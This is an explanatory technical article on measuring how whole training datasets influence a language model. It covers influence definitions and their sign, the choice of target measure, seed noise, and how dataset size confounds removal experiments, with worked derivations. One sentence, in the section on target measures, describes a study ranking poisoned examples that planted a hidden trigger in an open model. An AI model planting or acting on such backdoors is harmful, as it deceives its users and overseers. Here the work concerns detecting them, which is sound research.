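# Measuring how much a whole dataset influences a trained model, and comparing datasets of different sizes

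## What does it mean to say that a dataset influenced a model?

Training data attribution is the study of how a machine-learning model's behaviour depends on its training data. Much of the work concerns single examples, such as the sentence that led a model to a particular answer. But developers of language models assemble their training data from many collections, such as news articles, encyclopedia pages, novels and forum posts, and they often want to know how a whole collection affected the model. They may be looking for the origin of a harmful behaviour, or deciding whether to use the collection to train the next model.

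Researchers usually define a dataset's influence on a model by comparing the model with the one the same developers would have obtained without the dataset. The result depends heavily on the details of the comparison.

### How a language model learns

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The *loss* on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns it, usually averaged over the tokens, so a higher probability means a lower loss.

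Training reduces the loss on the training examples in small steps. At each *training step*, the training program draws a small set of examples, the *batch*, computes how the loss on the batch changes with each parameter, and moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers that loss. A *pass* over the data, or epoch, ends when every example has been used once.

In *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, Isonuma and Titov (2024) trained a language model for 40,000 steps with 8 examples per batch. The model had 125 million parameters, which was very small even then. The 320,000 examples, each 1,024 tokens long, came from eight datasets. In one version of the experiment, every dataset supplied 40,000 examples. In the other, a collection of web pages called Pile-CC supplied 96,000, or 30 percent, while Wikipedia, the forum HackerNews and the old books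 of Project Gutenberg supplied 16,000 each, or 5 percent. Both versions used one pass over the data. The eight datasets, together with the share of training that comes from each, are the *training mixture*.

### The definition and its sign

Let Z be one dataset in the mixture. Train one model on everything and another on everything except Z, then measure the behaviour of interest in both. The *leave-dataset-out influence* of Z is the result without Z minus the result with it:

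$$I_f(Z) = f(\theta_{-Z}) - f(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters of the model trained on all the data, $\theta_{-Z}$ the parameters of the model trained without Z, and $f$ the *target measure*, the number that describes the behaviour. The formula does not specify how long to train the model without Z, and this choice matters more when Z is larger.

Isonuma and Titov measured influence by the loss on a test text. One of their test sets was ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated toxic statements about minority groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average loss per token on these statements is 3.0 with Z in the mixture and 3.1 without it. The influence of Z is then 3.1 − 3.0 = +0.1, which means that Z made the toxic text more probable. Over a sentence of 20 tokens, this difference adds up to 2. Because the loss uses natural logarithms, the sentence is about e² ≈ 7.4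 times as probable under the model trained with Z. A negative influence would mean that Z made the toxic text less probable, perhaps by pulling the model towards a different kind of prose.

The sign of an influence is easy to get wrong because it depends on the target measure and the order of subtraction. If the measure is the loss on a test set of correct answers, a positive influence means that Z helped. If the measure is the rate of toxic answers instead of the loss on toxic text, a dataset that promotes toxicity has a *negative* influence, since the rate falls when the dataset is removed. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) uses the order of subtraction above, whereas *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) puts the model with all the data first. Anyone comparing numbers between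 papers has to check both the measure and the order.

### The choice of target measure

Work on language models mostly measures influence by the loss on some fixed text, the rate of a behaviour in the model's generated answers, or accuracy on a benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions. These measures can disagree because the loss registers any change in the probability of a given wording, while what the model writes depends on which wordings are most probable. A toxic sentence can become ten times as probable and still never appear if it was extremely improbable to begin with, and a small shift between two nearly equally probable answers can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Isonuma and Titov's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with false answers attached, therefore show how probable those particular false answers are, but not how often the model answers falsely when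 someone asks.

Recent evidence is mixed on how closely loss tracks capability in practice. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that benchmark results plotted against validation loss, the loss on text held back from training, fall on a single curve for models of several sizes and several ways of stretching limited data. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds a looser link among eight versions of a 150-million-parameter model. Every altered version beat the baseline's average accuracy of 41.0 percent, but the version with the lowest loss ranked second in accuracy, at 42.9 percent. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which ranks twenty-five training corpora, finds that the loss of small models on generic text correlates poorly with later benchmark performance.

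These findings may not conflict. A lower loss could be a good sign among models that learn from much the same material in different ways, but a poor one among models that learn from different material, because training on a corpus that resembles generic text lowers the loss on generic text. If so, the evidence against relying on loss matters more here than the evidence for it, since the purpose of measuring a dataset's influence is to compare different kinds of material. Benchmark accuracy is not an easy alternative, because in small models it is noisy or no better than guessing. For the hardest benchmarks, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* measures the loss on the correct answer, which still changes when accuracy does not. Loss on text close to the behaviour in question seems a reasonable compromise, as long as nobody describes it as the behaviour itself.

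The choice can even change whether a dataset appears to help or harm a model. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) mixed clean web text with increasing amounts of text from the forum 4chan. The more 4chan text the training data included, the more toxic the base model was. But after the models were steered away from toxicity, those trained on more 4chan text were less toxic. A developer who ships only steered models would therefore want to measure the dataset's influence after steering.

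*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) isolates the same dependence on the choice of measure by holding the model and the training data fixed. The task was to find the poisoned examples that had planted a hidden trigger in Qwen3-8B, an open model. A method that compares gradients (the directions in which examples push the parameters) scored 0.596, where 1 is a perfect ranking, when it used the loss on the explanation part of the answer. The same method scored 0.242 when it used a measure called the answer margin.

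### Removing, reweighting and replacing

Once the target measure is fixed, we still have to choose what we imagine doing to the data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three actions. The paper gives the first two formulas for a single document, and they are written below for a whole dataset Z.

- Removal, $f(\theta_{-Z}) - f(\theta)$. What would the model be like with no Wikipedia text at all?
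- Reweighting, $\partial f(\theta_\varepsilon)/\partial \varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$, where each example in Z counts $1 + \varepsilon$ times in the loss. How fast does the measure begin to move if Wikipedia counts for slightly more?
- Mixture replacement, $f(\theta_{w'}) - f(\theta_w)$, where $w$ and $w'$ are two lists of shares. What happens if Wikipedia goes from 5 to 15 percent and Pile-CC from 30 to 20?

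Removal and reweighting can give different measures of Z's influence. We can compare them by plotting the target measure against the weight of Z, retraining the model at each weight from 1 down to 0. Removal gives the difference in height between the two ends of the curve. Reweighting gives only the slope at weight 1, which is the rate at which the measure changes as weight is added. If the curve is straight, the slope is enough to work out the difference. But if Z teaches the model a fact and a tenth of Z would have been enough, the curve stays flat for most of the way from 1 to 0 and drops near the end. The slope at weight 1 is then close to zero, even though removal would wipe out the fact.

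Koh and colleagues tested how inaccurate predictions from the slope are in logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. They removed coherent groups of between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training examples. The predictions ranked the groups' effects in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predicted sizes of the effects were wrong, and usually too small. The researchers also constructed counterexamples showing that this pattern is not guaranteed in general.

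The gap is wider with neural networks. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) studied influence functions, the standard formulas for estimating the slope without retraining. They deleted single examples from the training data of five small networks that classify handwritten digits, retrained from scratch, and compared the change in test loss with the estimates. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. The same estimates correlated at 0.81 to 0.99 with a quantity that few people had meant to estimate: the change from starting with the finished model and pushing it away from the example, with a penalty for departing from its existing parameters and predictions.

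Those experiments are four years old and small, but newer work on language models is consistent with them. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models of one to seven billion parameters and studied abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence functions to find the training examples with the largest estimated effects, in either direction, on the log-probability of abstaining answers. Then they took 2.5 percent of the data from the ends of that ranking and either deleted it or doubled its weight. The abstention rate changed erratically, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction. When they instead kept the questions in those examples and rewrote the responses, abstention rose or fell as intended. The cause of the first result is uncertain because the test differed from the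 prediction in two ways. The prediction was about how a tiny reweighting would affect a log-probability, while the test made a large reweighting and measured how often the model abstained. Either difference could have made the prediction fail. The rewriting result is easier to interpret, and it shows that rewriting the responses in a set of examples can have a strong effect even when deleting or upweighting the same examples does not.

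Replacing a mixture also differs from removal because it can increase a dataset's share. Removing Wikipedia compares a share of 5 percent with zero, which doesn't show what happens at 15 percent or what the model loses when Pile-CC shrinks to make room. The model may already have learned most of what it can from Wikipedia from the first 5 percent. Matlin and colleagues argue more generally that data that helped form an ability can be nearly useless once the model has it, while data that contributed little so far may become useful later. They conclude that past influence is a bad rule for setting future weights, and that the value of a change depends on the current state of the model, the rest of the mixture and the amount of training left.

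The claims "this dataset caused the behaviour" and "this dataset is worth including next time" need separate evidence. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), a major lesson of recent work in the field is to keep the quantity one wants separate from the approximation used to estimate it.

### Why one pair of models is not enough

Training involves chance. The parameters start from random values and the examples arrive in random order, so two runs on identical data produce two different models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat a trained model as a single draw from a distribution that the dataset determines. Comparing one model that had Z with one that did not therefore mixes the effect of Z with the luck of two draws. The remedy is to compare averages over many runs:

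$$I_f(Z) = \mathbb{E}[f(\theta_{-Z})] - \mathbb{E}[f(\theta)]$$

A good estimate of average influence requires training many models, which would take too much compute with full pretraining runs. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 short question-and-answer records. For each record, they could then compare about 500 models trained on it with about 500 that were not.

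Smaller designs can still be informative if the effect is consistent. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, compares removing relevant training text with removing a matched random group, across five models and fifteen grammatical phenomena. Removing the relevant text lowered accuracy more in all 75 cases. But a significance test that flips signs across five models has only 32 possible arrangements, so its p-value can never go below about 3 percent, however clear the effect. The size of this seed noise relative to the effect of a typical dataset has to be measured.

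One can also control for randomness by giving both runs the same starting values and, as far as the changed data allow, the same order of examples. *MAGIC* (2025) calls the resulting problem single-model attribution. This approach suits a developer who wants to know about the particular model they released, and averaging the results over several seeds estimates the average influence across runs. But a result from one seed is a weak basis for decisions about future training. *f-INE* (2025) warns that data with little apparent influence in one run can matter in the next, so deleting it may unexpectedly reduce performance.

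An average across training runs can also miss a dataset's influence. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary widely between runs. A dataset could in principle leave the average rate of a rare harmful behaviour unchanged while making an occasional run much worse.

### From single examples to whole datasets

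Most attribution methods score single examples, but the scores of all the examples in a dataset need not add up to the effect the dataset has when the model is actually retrained. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that the standard formula allows scores to be added only because it treats the curve described above as a straight line.

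Near-duplicates show the failure clearly. Meeus and colleagues planted groups of five almost identical records in their data. Removing one such record changed the loss on it by 0.495 on average, against 1.410 for a unique record, because its near-copies stayed in the data and had much the same effect. But the models reproduced the answers in the near-duplicates far better than those in unique records. The overlap between the generated and the true answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.363 for near-duplicates and 0.070 for unique records. Adding up one-at-a-time removals would thus give the group a low score even though the models had learned its text best. Heo and colleagues note that the error is reversed when one *adds* data. Two near-duplicates each look valuable alone, but the second contributes almost nothing once the first is in, so the sum counts the same benefit twice.

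Whole datasets can overlap with one another in the same way. Examples within a single dataset can also have opposing effects. A large web collection may contain some pages that make toxic text more probable and others that make it less probable, so its overall influence can be near zero even though both effects are strong.

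## Why does retraining on all the remaining data mix size with content?

The simplest way to retrain a model without a dataset Z is to make one pass through the remaining data, just as the developers made one pass through the full mixture. This method, called *drop-and-shrink retraining*, shortens the training run by the number of examples in Z.

Isonuma and Titov attribute this definition to Koh and colleagues and write it as

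$$\theta_{-Z} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{z \in D \setminus Z} L(z, \theta)$$

where $D$ is the full mixture, $D \setminus Z$ is everything in it except Z, and $L$ is the training loss. They object that the definition overstates the influence of large datasets, because removing a large dataset also removes much of the training. People who ask about a dataset's influence, they argue, mostly want to know whether its type of text matters.

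In the paper's unequal mixture, the full run takes 40,000 steps. Removing Pile-CC leaves 224,000 sequences, enough for 28,000 steps, while removing Wikipedia leaves 304,000, enough for 38,000. The model trained without Pile-CC therefore learns nothing from Pile-CC and also trains for 12,000 fewer steps than the original. Either difference could raise its loss, and the measurement cannot separate their effects, a problem called the *size confound*.

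In an appendix, Isonuma and Titov compare two ways of retraining on this mixture, measuring influence by the loss on the toxic statements in ToxiGen. With drop-and-shrink retraining, the larger datasets had more influence. When the researchers instead trained every model for the same number of steps, they no longer saw the larger datasets' influence overestimated. The link between size and influence is weak evidence by itself, since a large dataset may happen to contain the most relevant text. Pile-CC was one of the two most influential datasets for ToxiGen in their main experiments, which used the fixed number of steps, so some of its high score under drop-and-shrink retraining probably reflects its content. The change between the two methods is better evidence because both use the same datasets, but it comes from one small model, one mixture and one test set.

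### Models trained to convergence

The objection applies much less to the experiments of Koh and colleagues than to language models. Taken literally, the formula above defines $\theta_{-Z}$ as the parameters with the lowest possible loss on the remaining data, regardless of the number of training steps. Koh and colleagues could use this definition directly because they used logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. The loss of such a model has a single lowest point, which standard software can find. After removing a group of examples, they refitted the model to its new lowest point, so having fewer examples did not leave it half-trained.

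We can work out what remains of the size effect in this setting. Let $S(\theta)$ be the summed loss on all the training examples and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose we remove a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, and the removed part has exactly the same composition as the rest. The new model then minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,S(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Without the penalty, the factor $(1-\alpha)$ would not move the lowest point, so the size of the removed group would have no effect. With the penalty, the removal is equivalent to raising $\lambda$ to $\lambda/(1-\alpha)$. Removing 30 percent of the data makes the penalty 43 percent stronger relative to the loss, which matters little if the penalty was already weak.

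A random sample never has exactly the same composition as the rest of the data, so removing it also moves the fitted parameters a little by chance. Koh and colleagues expect the parameters to stay close to the original ones when the training set is large, even if the sample is a considerable fraction of it. The change in size is therefore largely not a problem for small models trained to convergence on plentiful data. It matters more when examples are scarce relative to the number of parameters, because each lost example then makes the fit noticeably less reliable. It matters even more for a language model trained for one pass, because its loss is usually still falling when the data runs out.

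Two case studies by Koh and colleagues show that larger groups of training examples need not have more influence in converged models. The first used MultiNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs that 380 crowdworkers helped to write. The model judges whether the sentences in a pair agree, contradict each other or do neither. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence on test performance, although the most prolific worker wrote 35,000, almost 9 percent of the total. The second study used sentences about chemicals and diseases that automatic rules had labelled. Rules that labelled more examples did have more influence, but each rule could give only one of the two possible labels, so removing a large group changed the balance between positive and negative examples. Koh and colleagues attribute the correlation at least partly to this change in balance, which is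 an effect of content.

### Splitting the measured effect in two

For a model trained in one pass, we can separate the two effects exactly. Let $f(M, n)$ be the average target measure for models trained on $n$ examples from a mixture $M$. Let $N$ be the number of examples in the full mixture $D$, and $k$ the number in Z. Drop-and-shrink retraining measures the left-hand side of this equation:

$$f(D \setminus Z,\, N-k) - f(D, N) = \underbrace{f(D,\, N-k) - f(D, N)}_{\text{size part}} + \underbrace{f(D \setminus Z,\, N-k) - f(D,\, N-k)}_{\text{content part}}$$

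The equation holds for any model and any measure, because the term $f(D, N-k)$ appears once with each sign and cancels.

The size part is the effect of training on less of the same mixture, so it is the same for any two datasets with the same number of examples. The content part compares two runs of the same, shorter length, one with Z in the mixture and one without. For Pile-CC, both runs use 224,000 sequences. In the run on the original mixture, 67,200 of these come from Pile-CC, and in the other run they are replaced with text from the remaining seven datasets. A content part of zero therefore means that the other datasets would have served equally well, even if the model learned a great deal from Pile-CC. The content part still depends on how many examples Z contains, because removing a larger dataset means replacing more of the run.

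An ordinary drop-and-shrink experiment provides every term except $f(D, N-k)$, the result of a shorter run on the original mixture. We can measure it by discarding $k$ random examples from the whole mixture and training on the rest with the same settings. Random removal roughly preserves the datasets' proportions. For example, discarding 96,000 random sequences from Isonuma and Titov's mixture removes about 28,800 from Pile-CC and 4,800 from Wikipedia, so their shares stay near 30 and 5 percent. The change from the original model, averaged over random draws and training runs, is the size part. Subtracting it from the effect of removing Z gives the content part.

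The random sample has to come from the whole mixture, including Z. If it came only from the other datasets, removing it would raise Z's share of the mixture, and the control would change content as well as size. Where documents differ in length, the sample should match Z in number of tokens rather than number of documents. The two shorter runs also need the same learning-rate schedule, which makes the training steps smaller towards the end. A run that stops halfway through its schedule usually has a higher loss than one that completes a shorter schedule.

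The control need not double the compute an experiment uses, because datasets of equal size can share a control. For example, Isonuma and Titov's unequal mixture has eight datasets but only five different sizes. Researchers who test attribution methods may already have suitable models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a common test, the linear datamodeling score, which checks whether a method predicts the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. A model from such a test can serve as a control if its subset is the right size and it was trained with the same settings.

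The split is exact but not unique. We could instead remove Z first, keeping the run at its full length, and then shorten the run. The two changes would add up to the same total, but each could differ in size from its counterpart above, because the effect of removing Z may depend on the length of the run.

### An example with identical content

If someone shuffled all 320,000 sequences in Isonuma and Titov's mixture and divided them into eight files of the original sizes, the files' contents would be interchangeable. Every content part would be zero, and any influence that drop-and-shrink retraining assigned to a file would come from its size.

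To calculate that influence, we need to know how the loss depends on the amount of data. Suppose that the *reducible loss*, the part that disappears as the amount of training data grows without limit, is proportional to $n^{-0.28}$ for $n$ sequences. The exponent is an assumption made for this example. Removing $k$ of the $N$ sequences then multiplies the reducible loss by

$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^{-0.28}$$

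For Pile-CC this is $0.70^{-0.28} \approx 1.105$, a rise of about 10.5 percent. For Wikipedia it is $0.95^{-0.28} \approx 1.014$, a rise of about 1.4 percent.

| File removed | Sequences | Steps left | Rise in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | 96,000 | 28,000 | 10.5% |
| OpenWebText2 | 64,000 | 32,000 | 6.4% |
| CCNewsV2 | 48,000 | 34,000 | 4.7% |
| BookCorpus or CC-Stories | 32,000 | 36,000 | 3.0% |
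| Project Gutenberg, HackerNews or Wikipedia | 16,000 | 38,000 | 1.4% |

Pile-CC appears about seven times as influential as Wikipedia, although the two files contain the same kind of text. The ratio is greater than the sixfold difference in size because the curve gets steeper as data becomes scarcer, so each further sequence removed has a larger effect than the one before. The ratio stays between seven and seven and a half across a wide range of assumed exponents. With an exponent of 0.1, the rises are 3.6 percent for Pile-CC and 0.5 percent for Wikipedia, and with 0.5 they are 19.5 and 2.6 percent.

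The effect is large enough in absolute terms to mislead. If the original loss were 3.0, of which 1.0 was reducible, removing Pile-CC would raise the loss by about 0.105, to 3.105. That increase is slightly larger than the +0.1 influence that made a toxic sentence far more probable in the first section's invented example.

The confound can reverse the sign of an influence. Suppose Pile-CC were worse than the other datasets, so that replacing it with their text in a run of 224,000 sequences lowered the reducible loss by 5 percent. Drop-and-shrink retraining would multiply the reducible loss by $1.105 \times 0.95 \approx 1.05$, and Pile-CC would look helpful because removing it raised the loss. Giving all the datasets the same size makes their ranking fair, but the sign can still be wrong. In Isonuma and Titov's other mixture, with 40,000 sequences from each dataset, every removal would raise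 the reducible loss by 3.8 percent through size alone, so a slightly harmful dataset could appear useful.

These figures apply to a loss that falls steadily during training. Other target measures may behave differently. For example, a model could give more toxic answers as it gets better at imitating its training text, and a shorter run would then reduce toxicity even if the mixture stayed the same.

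### Removing half of a corpus

The missing control affects how we interpret a recent experiment on toxicity. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model, on a billion tokens of web text. They used influence functions to estimate how strongly each training example promoted toxic completions. Then they removed the highest-scoring examples, between 1 and 50 percent of the total, and retrained the model from scratch.

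Removing up to 10 percent of the examples reduced toxicity by no more than 10 percent. Removing half reduced it by 33 percent but also made the model worse in general. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose by 21 percent on ordinary web text, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 13 percent. Coalson and colleagues conclude that the standard method fails to find the toxic data and can remove examples that matter for general performance. Matlin and colleagues also fault the scoring, saying that a document's score mixes the effects of common function words, stray tokens in harmless text and toxic passages. Neither explanation accounts for the effect of training on half as many examples.

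Coalson and colleagues report no run in which they removed a random half, so we cannot tell how much of the damage came from losing those particular examples and how much from having only half a billion tokens to learn from. A rough calculation suggests that the amount of data alone could matter a great deal. Under the exponent assumed above, halving the data raises the reducible loss by 21 percent. Perplexity also rose by 21 percent, but the match is a coincidence, since the two percentages measure different things. The original perplexity of 25.84 corresponds to a loss of 3.25, and the rise in perplexity adds 0.19 to that loss. Halving the data would explain the whole increase if 0.89 of the original 3.25 were reducible. Nothing in the paper establishes that figure, but it is not obviously too high for a model trained on so little text.

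It is also unclear whether the retraining was shorter than the original training. Coalson and colleagues give their general settings as four passes over the data and 4 billion tokens. With half the data, four passes would come to 2 billion tokens, and reaching 4 billion would take eight passes. In either case, the right control would be a model trained the same way on a random half of the data. It would measure the effect of a shorter run if the retraining used four passes, or of more repetition if it used eight.

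The control would also help with the toxicity result, because some of the 33 percent reduction might come from the model predicting its training text less well. The evidence for this is slight. Among the paper's untreated Pythia models, the average toxicity score rises from 0.557 to 0.585 between 160 million and 1 billion parameters, while perplexity falls from 25.84 to 18.74. Those models differ in size rather than in the amount of training data. The change in toxicity is also small, so it would be surprising if a random removal accounted for most of the reduction.

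For comparison with their own method, Coalson and colleagues also removed examples that a toxicity classifier had flagged and replaced them with clean text, which kept the amount of training text roughly the same. The average toxicity score of the 160-million-parameter model fell by 39 percent, from 0.557 to 0.339, while its perplexity barely changed, at 25.63. This comparison somewhat favours classifier filtering, because the researchers measured toxicity with the same classifier. Even so, the result suggests that a model can become much less toxic without the general damage that followed the removal of half the corpus.

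They also tested a much smaller change on a model with 410 million parameters. They refined their influence scores to the level of individual tokens and ignored the loss on about 2 percent of the training tokens, leaving the surrounding text in place. The toxicity score fell from 0.571 to about 0.30, and perplexity stayed at 20.8. Under the assumed exponent, losing a random 2 percent of the data would raise the reducible loss by only about 0.6 percent, so content must explain nearly all of the drop in toxicity. The size confound nearly disappears when the removed part is this small.

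Some studies avoid part of the problem by removing equal amounts of data in every run they compare. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, each method selects ten training examples per entity to remove before retraining. *Rewriting History* (2025) replaces documents instead of deleting them. Documents chosen by a keyword-search formula had a greater effect on what models learned than those chosen by a neural search system, even when researchers replaced the same number of each. Equal counts make the methods comparable with one another. But when researchers delete examples, the retrained models differ from the original in dataset size, so comparing them with the original still requires a random removal.

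Groups of data rarely have equal sizes. *GUDA* (2026), a study of diffusion models (which are widely used to generate images), defines a group's influence by comparing a model trained on all the data with one trained on everything outside the group. If training length scales with the amount of data, then the larger a group is, the larger the part of its influence that comes from size, whatever the group contains.

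### When size belongs in the answer

Mixing size with content is an error only if the question is about content. Isonuma and Titov consider a developer choosing datasets for a fixed amount of compute. The length of the training run is already set, so the performance lost in a shorter run doesn't affect the choice.

Suppose a publisher that provides 30 percent of a developer's training text refuses to renew its licence. If the developer cannot find other text and does not want to repeat the remaining text, the next run will be 30 percent shorter. The total effect of drop-and-shrink retraining is then the right estimate of the loss, and subtracting the size part would understate it. If the developer can buy the same amount of text elsewhere, the size part no longer matters. The content part may still be the wrong estimate, because it compares the publisher's text with the rest of the current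 mixture rather than with the text that will replace it.

The measure should also include size when a developer wants to pay contributors for what they added. Koh and colleagues mention dividing credit between crowdworkers as one use of group influence. If two people write equally good examples and one writes six times as many, most people would expect that person to receive more, but a measure of content alone would give both contributions the same score.

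Drop-and-shrink influence accounts for size, but that alone does not make it a fair payment rule. In the example with identical text, removing Pile-CC has about 7.3 times the effect of removing Wikipedia, although Pile-CC has only six times as many sequences. Paying in proportion to influence would therefore give the owner of Pile-CC about 21 percent more per sequence. Contributors could also gain by combining their datasets. The owners of the three smallest files would get credit for a combined 4.3 percent if the developer removed the files one at a time, but 4.7 percent if the owners presented them as a single dataset.

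## What does a fixed number of training steps hold constant, and what does it change?

Isonuma and Titov deal with the size confound by keeping the length of training the same. When they remove a dataset Z, they train the new model for as many steps as the original and draw every batch from the data that remains. They write this method, *fixed-budget retraining*, as

$$\theta_{-Z} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} L(z_t, \theta), \qquad z_t \sim D \setminus Z$$

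where $T$ is the number of steps and $z_t$ is the batch at step $t$. The influence of Z is still the loss without it minus the loss with it. The notation is a little loose, since a language model does not reach the lowest possible loss on $T$ batches in $T$ updates. In practice, $\theta_{-Z}$ is simply the model that exists after step $T$.

In the paper's unequal mixture, $T$ is 40,000 steps whichever dataset is removed. Each new model therefore receives as many updates as the original, trains on as many tokens, and needs about the same amount of computation. This suits the developer Isonuma and Titov have in mind, who has a fixed amount of computation available.

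The finding that this method does not overestimate large datasets rests on comparing the influences with the datasets' sizes, because there was no independent true value to check it against. The finding is also narrow. A large dataset no longer gains influence just because removing it shortens training, but its size still affects the result in other ways.

### What takes the place of the removed text

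If a run has a fixed length, other text has to fill the steps that Z used to occupy. Sampling evenly from the remaining data gives these runs for the unequal mixture:

| | All datasets | Without Pile-CC | Without Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Different sequences available | 320,000 | 224,000 | 304,000 |
| Average uses of each sequence | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.05 |
| Share of Pile-CC | 30% | 0% | 31.6% |
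| Share of OpenWebText2 | 20% | 28.6% | 21.1% |
| Share of Wikipedia | 5% | 7.1% | 0% |

The model trained without Pile-CC trains on 43 percent more text from the other datasets. The measured influence of Pile-CC is therefore the difference between its effect on the original model's loss and the extra text's effect on the new model's loss.

The same problem arises in mixture experiments, where the ingredients' proportions must add up to one. As Minitab's *Cox's and Piepel's component directions through the design space* explains, changing one proportion forces offsetting changes in the others. If the other ingredients keep their ratios to one another, the mixture moves along *Cox's direction*. Sampling evenly from the remaining datasets preserves their ratios, so it moves the training mixture in this direction.

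The results can look strange. In Stat-Ease's *The Peculiar Math Behind Mixture Experiments*, a user of the company's statistics software asks why a plot shows several ingredients lowering the response when the model's coefficients suggest otherwise. The reply uses an imaginary blend of three sugars whose sweetness is

$$R = 1A + 2B + 3C$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the proportions. Equal parts give a sweetness of 2. Without sugar A, the blend is half B and half C, and its sweetness rises to 2.5, so A seems to make the blend less sweet. Without B the sweetness stays at 2, so B seems to do nothing. Both are sweet, but A is less sweet than what replaces it and B is exactly as sweet. A dataset whose fixed-budget influence is zero is in the same position as sugar B.

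### From share to influence

Below, we derive to first order how a dataset's influence depends on its share. We made the derivation for this discussion, and it has the same form as the sugar example.

Let $F$ be the target loss after $T$ steps as a function of the datasets' shares $w_1, \dots, w_m$, and let $g_i$ be the slope of $F$ with respect to $w_i$. No share can change alone, because the shares add up to one, but we can fit a formula for $F$ to the results of several mixtures and calculate the slopes from it. Another formula that fits equally well may have slopes that are all higher by the same constant, but this constant cancels below.

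Let $G = \sum_i w_i g_i$ be the average slope, weighted by share. Now remove Z, which has share $w$ and slope $g$. Its own share changes by $-w$. Each of the other shares is divided by $1-w$, so it rises by

$$\frac{w_j}{1-w} - w_j = \frac{w}{1-w}\,w_j$$

To first order, the change in the loss is the sum of each slope times the change in its share:

$$I(Z) \approx -wg + \frac{w}{1-w}\sum_{j \neq Z} w_j g_j$$

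The sum over the other datasets is $G - wg$, since $G$ covers all of them including Z. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

$$I(Z) \approx \frac{w}{1-w}\,(G - g)$$

The influence is positive if adding Z lowers the target loss faster than adding an average piece of the mixture. For sugar A, $w$ is one third, so the first factor is one half, and $G - g$ is $2 - 1$. The formula gives +0.5, which is exact here because sweetness is linear in the proportions.

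If all the datasets have the same content, every slope equals $G$ and every influence is zero, whatever their sizes. The shuffled files in the previous section would therefore all score zero, as long as there is enough fresh text for the whole run.

The influences also have to balance. Multiplying each one by $1-w_i$ and adding them up gives

$$\sum_i (1-w_i)\,I_i \approx \sum_i w_i\,(G - g_i) = G - G = 0$$

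Unless all the influences are about zero, some must be positive and others negative, even in a mixture of only excellent text. A negative score on a useful test set therefore means that Z is worse than the text that replaces it, but Z may still be much better than no text at all. If a developer deleted every dataset with a negative score and repeated the measurement, some of the remaining datasets would probably now have negative scores.

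Isonuma and Titov ran a small fine-tuning experiment that could have tested this balance. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on four synthetic tasks with 256 examples each, so the four influences should add up to roughly zero. But they published standardised influences, which average zero whatever the original values were. In one version, the two tasks that resembled the test task scored 1.26 and 0.69, and the two irrelevant tasks scored −1.06 and −0.89. These numbers rank the tasks, but we cannot tell from them whether the irrelevant tasks harmed the model.

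A dataset's share still matters when its content differs from the average. The factor $w/(1-w)$ is 0.429 for a share of 30 percent and 0.053 for a share of 5 percent. If Pile-CC and Wikipedia had the same advantage over the mixture average, $G - g$, Pile-CC would score about 8.1 times as high. That ratio is larger than the sixfold difference in size because Pile-CC makes up much of the average with which we are comparing it. We can instead compare Z only with the other datasets, whose average slope is $H = (G - wg)/(1-w)$. The same formula then becomes

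$$I(Z) \approx w\,(H - g)$$

and two datasets with equal advantages over their replacements have influences in proportion to their shares, six to one in this case.

With a fixed number of training steps, a dataset gets no credit for making the run longer, but a larger share of the training data still magnifies any difference between its content and its replacement's. If two datasets are better or worse than their replacements by the same amount, the larger one looks more helpful or more harmful. This is reasonable for measuring which dataset affected the trained model more, but it doesn't show which has the stronger effect per token.

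### Large removals

The formula takes the slopes at the original mixture and assumes that they stay the same until Z is gone. To see what this leaves out, let $u$ be the share of Z as it falls from $w$ to zero, with the other datasets keeping their ratios. The exact influence is the area under a curve:

$$I(Z) = \int_0^{w} \left[H(u) - g(u)\right] du$$

The approximation replaces this area with a rectangle whose height is the curve's value at $u = w$. The rectangle may be a fair substitute for a share of 5 percent, since the area is usually narrow, but the curve can bend more across the wider area of a 30 percent share.

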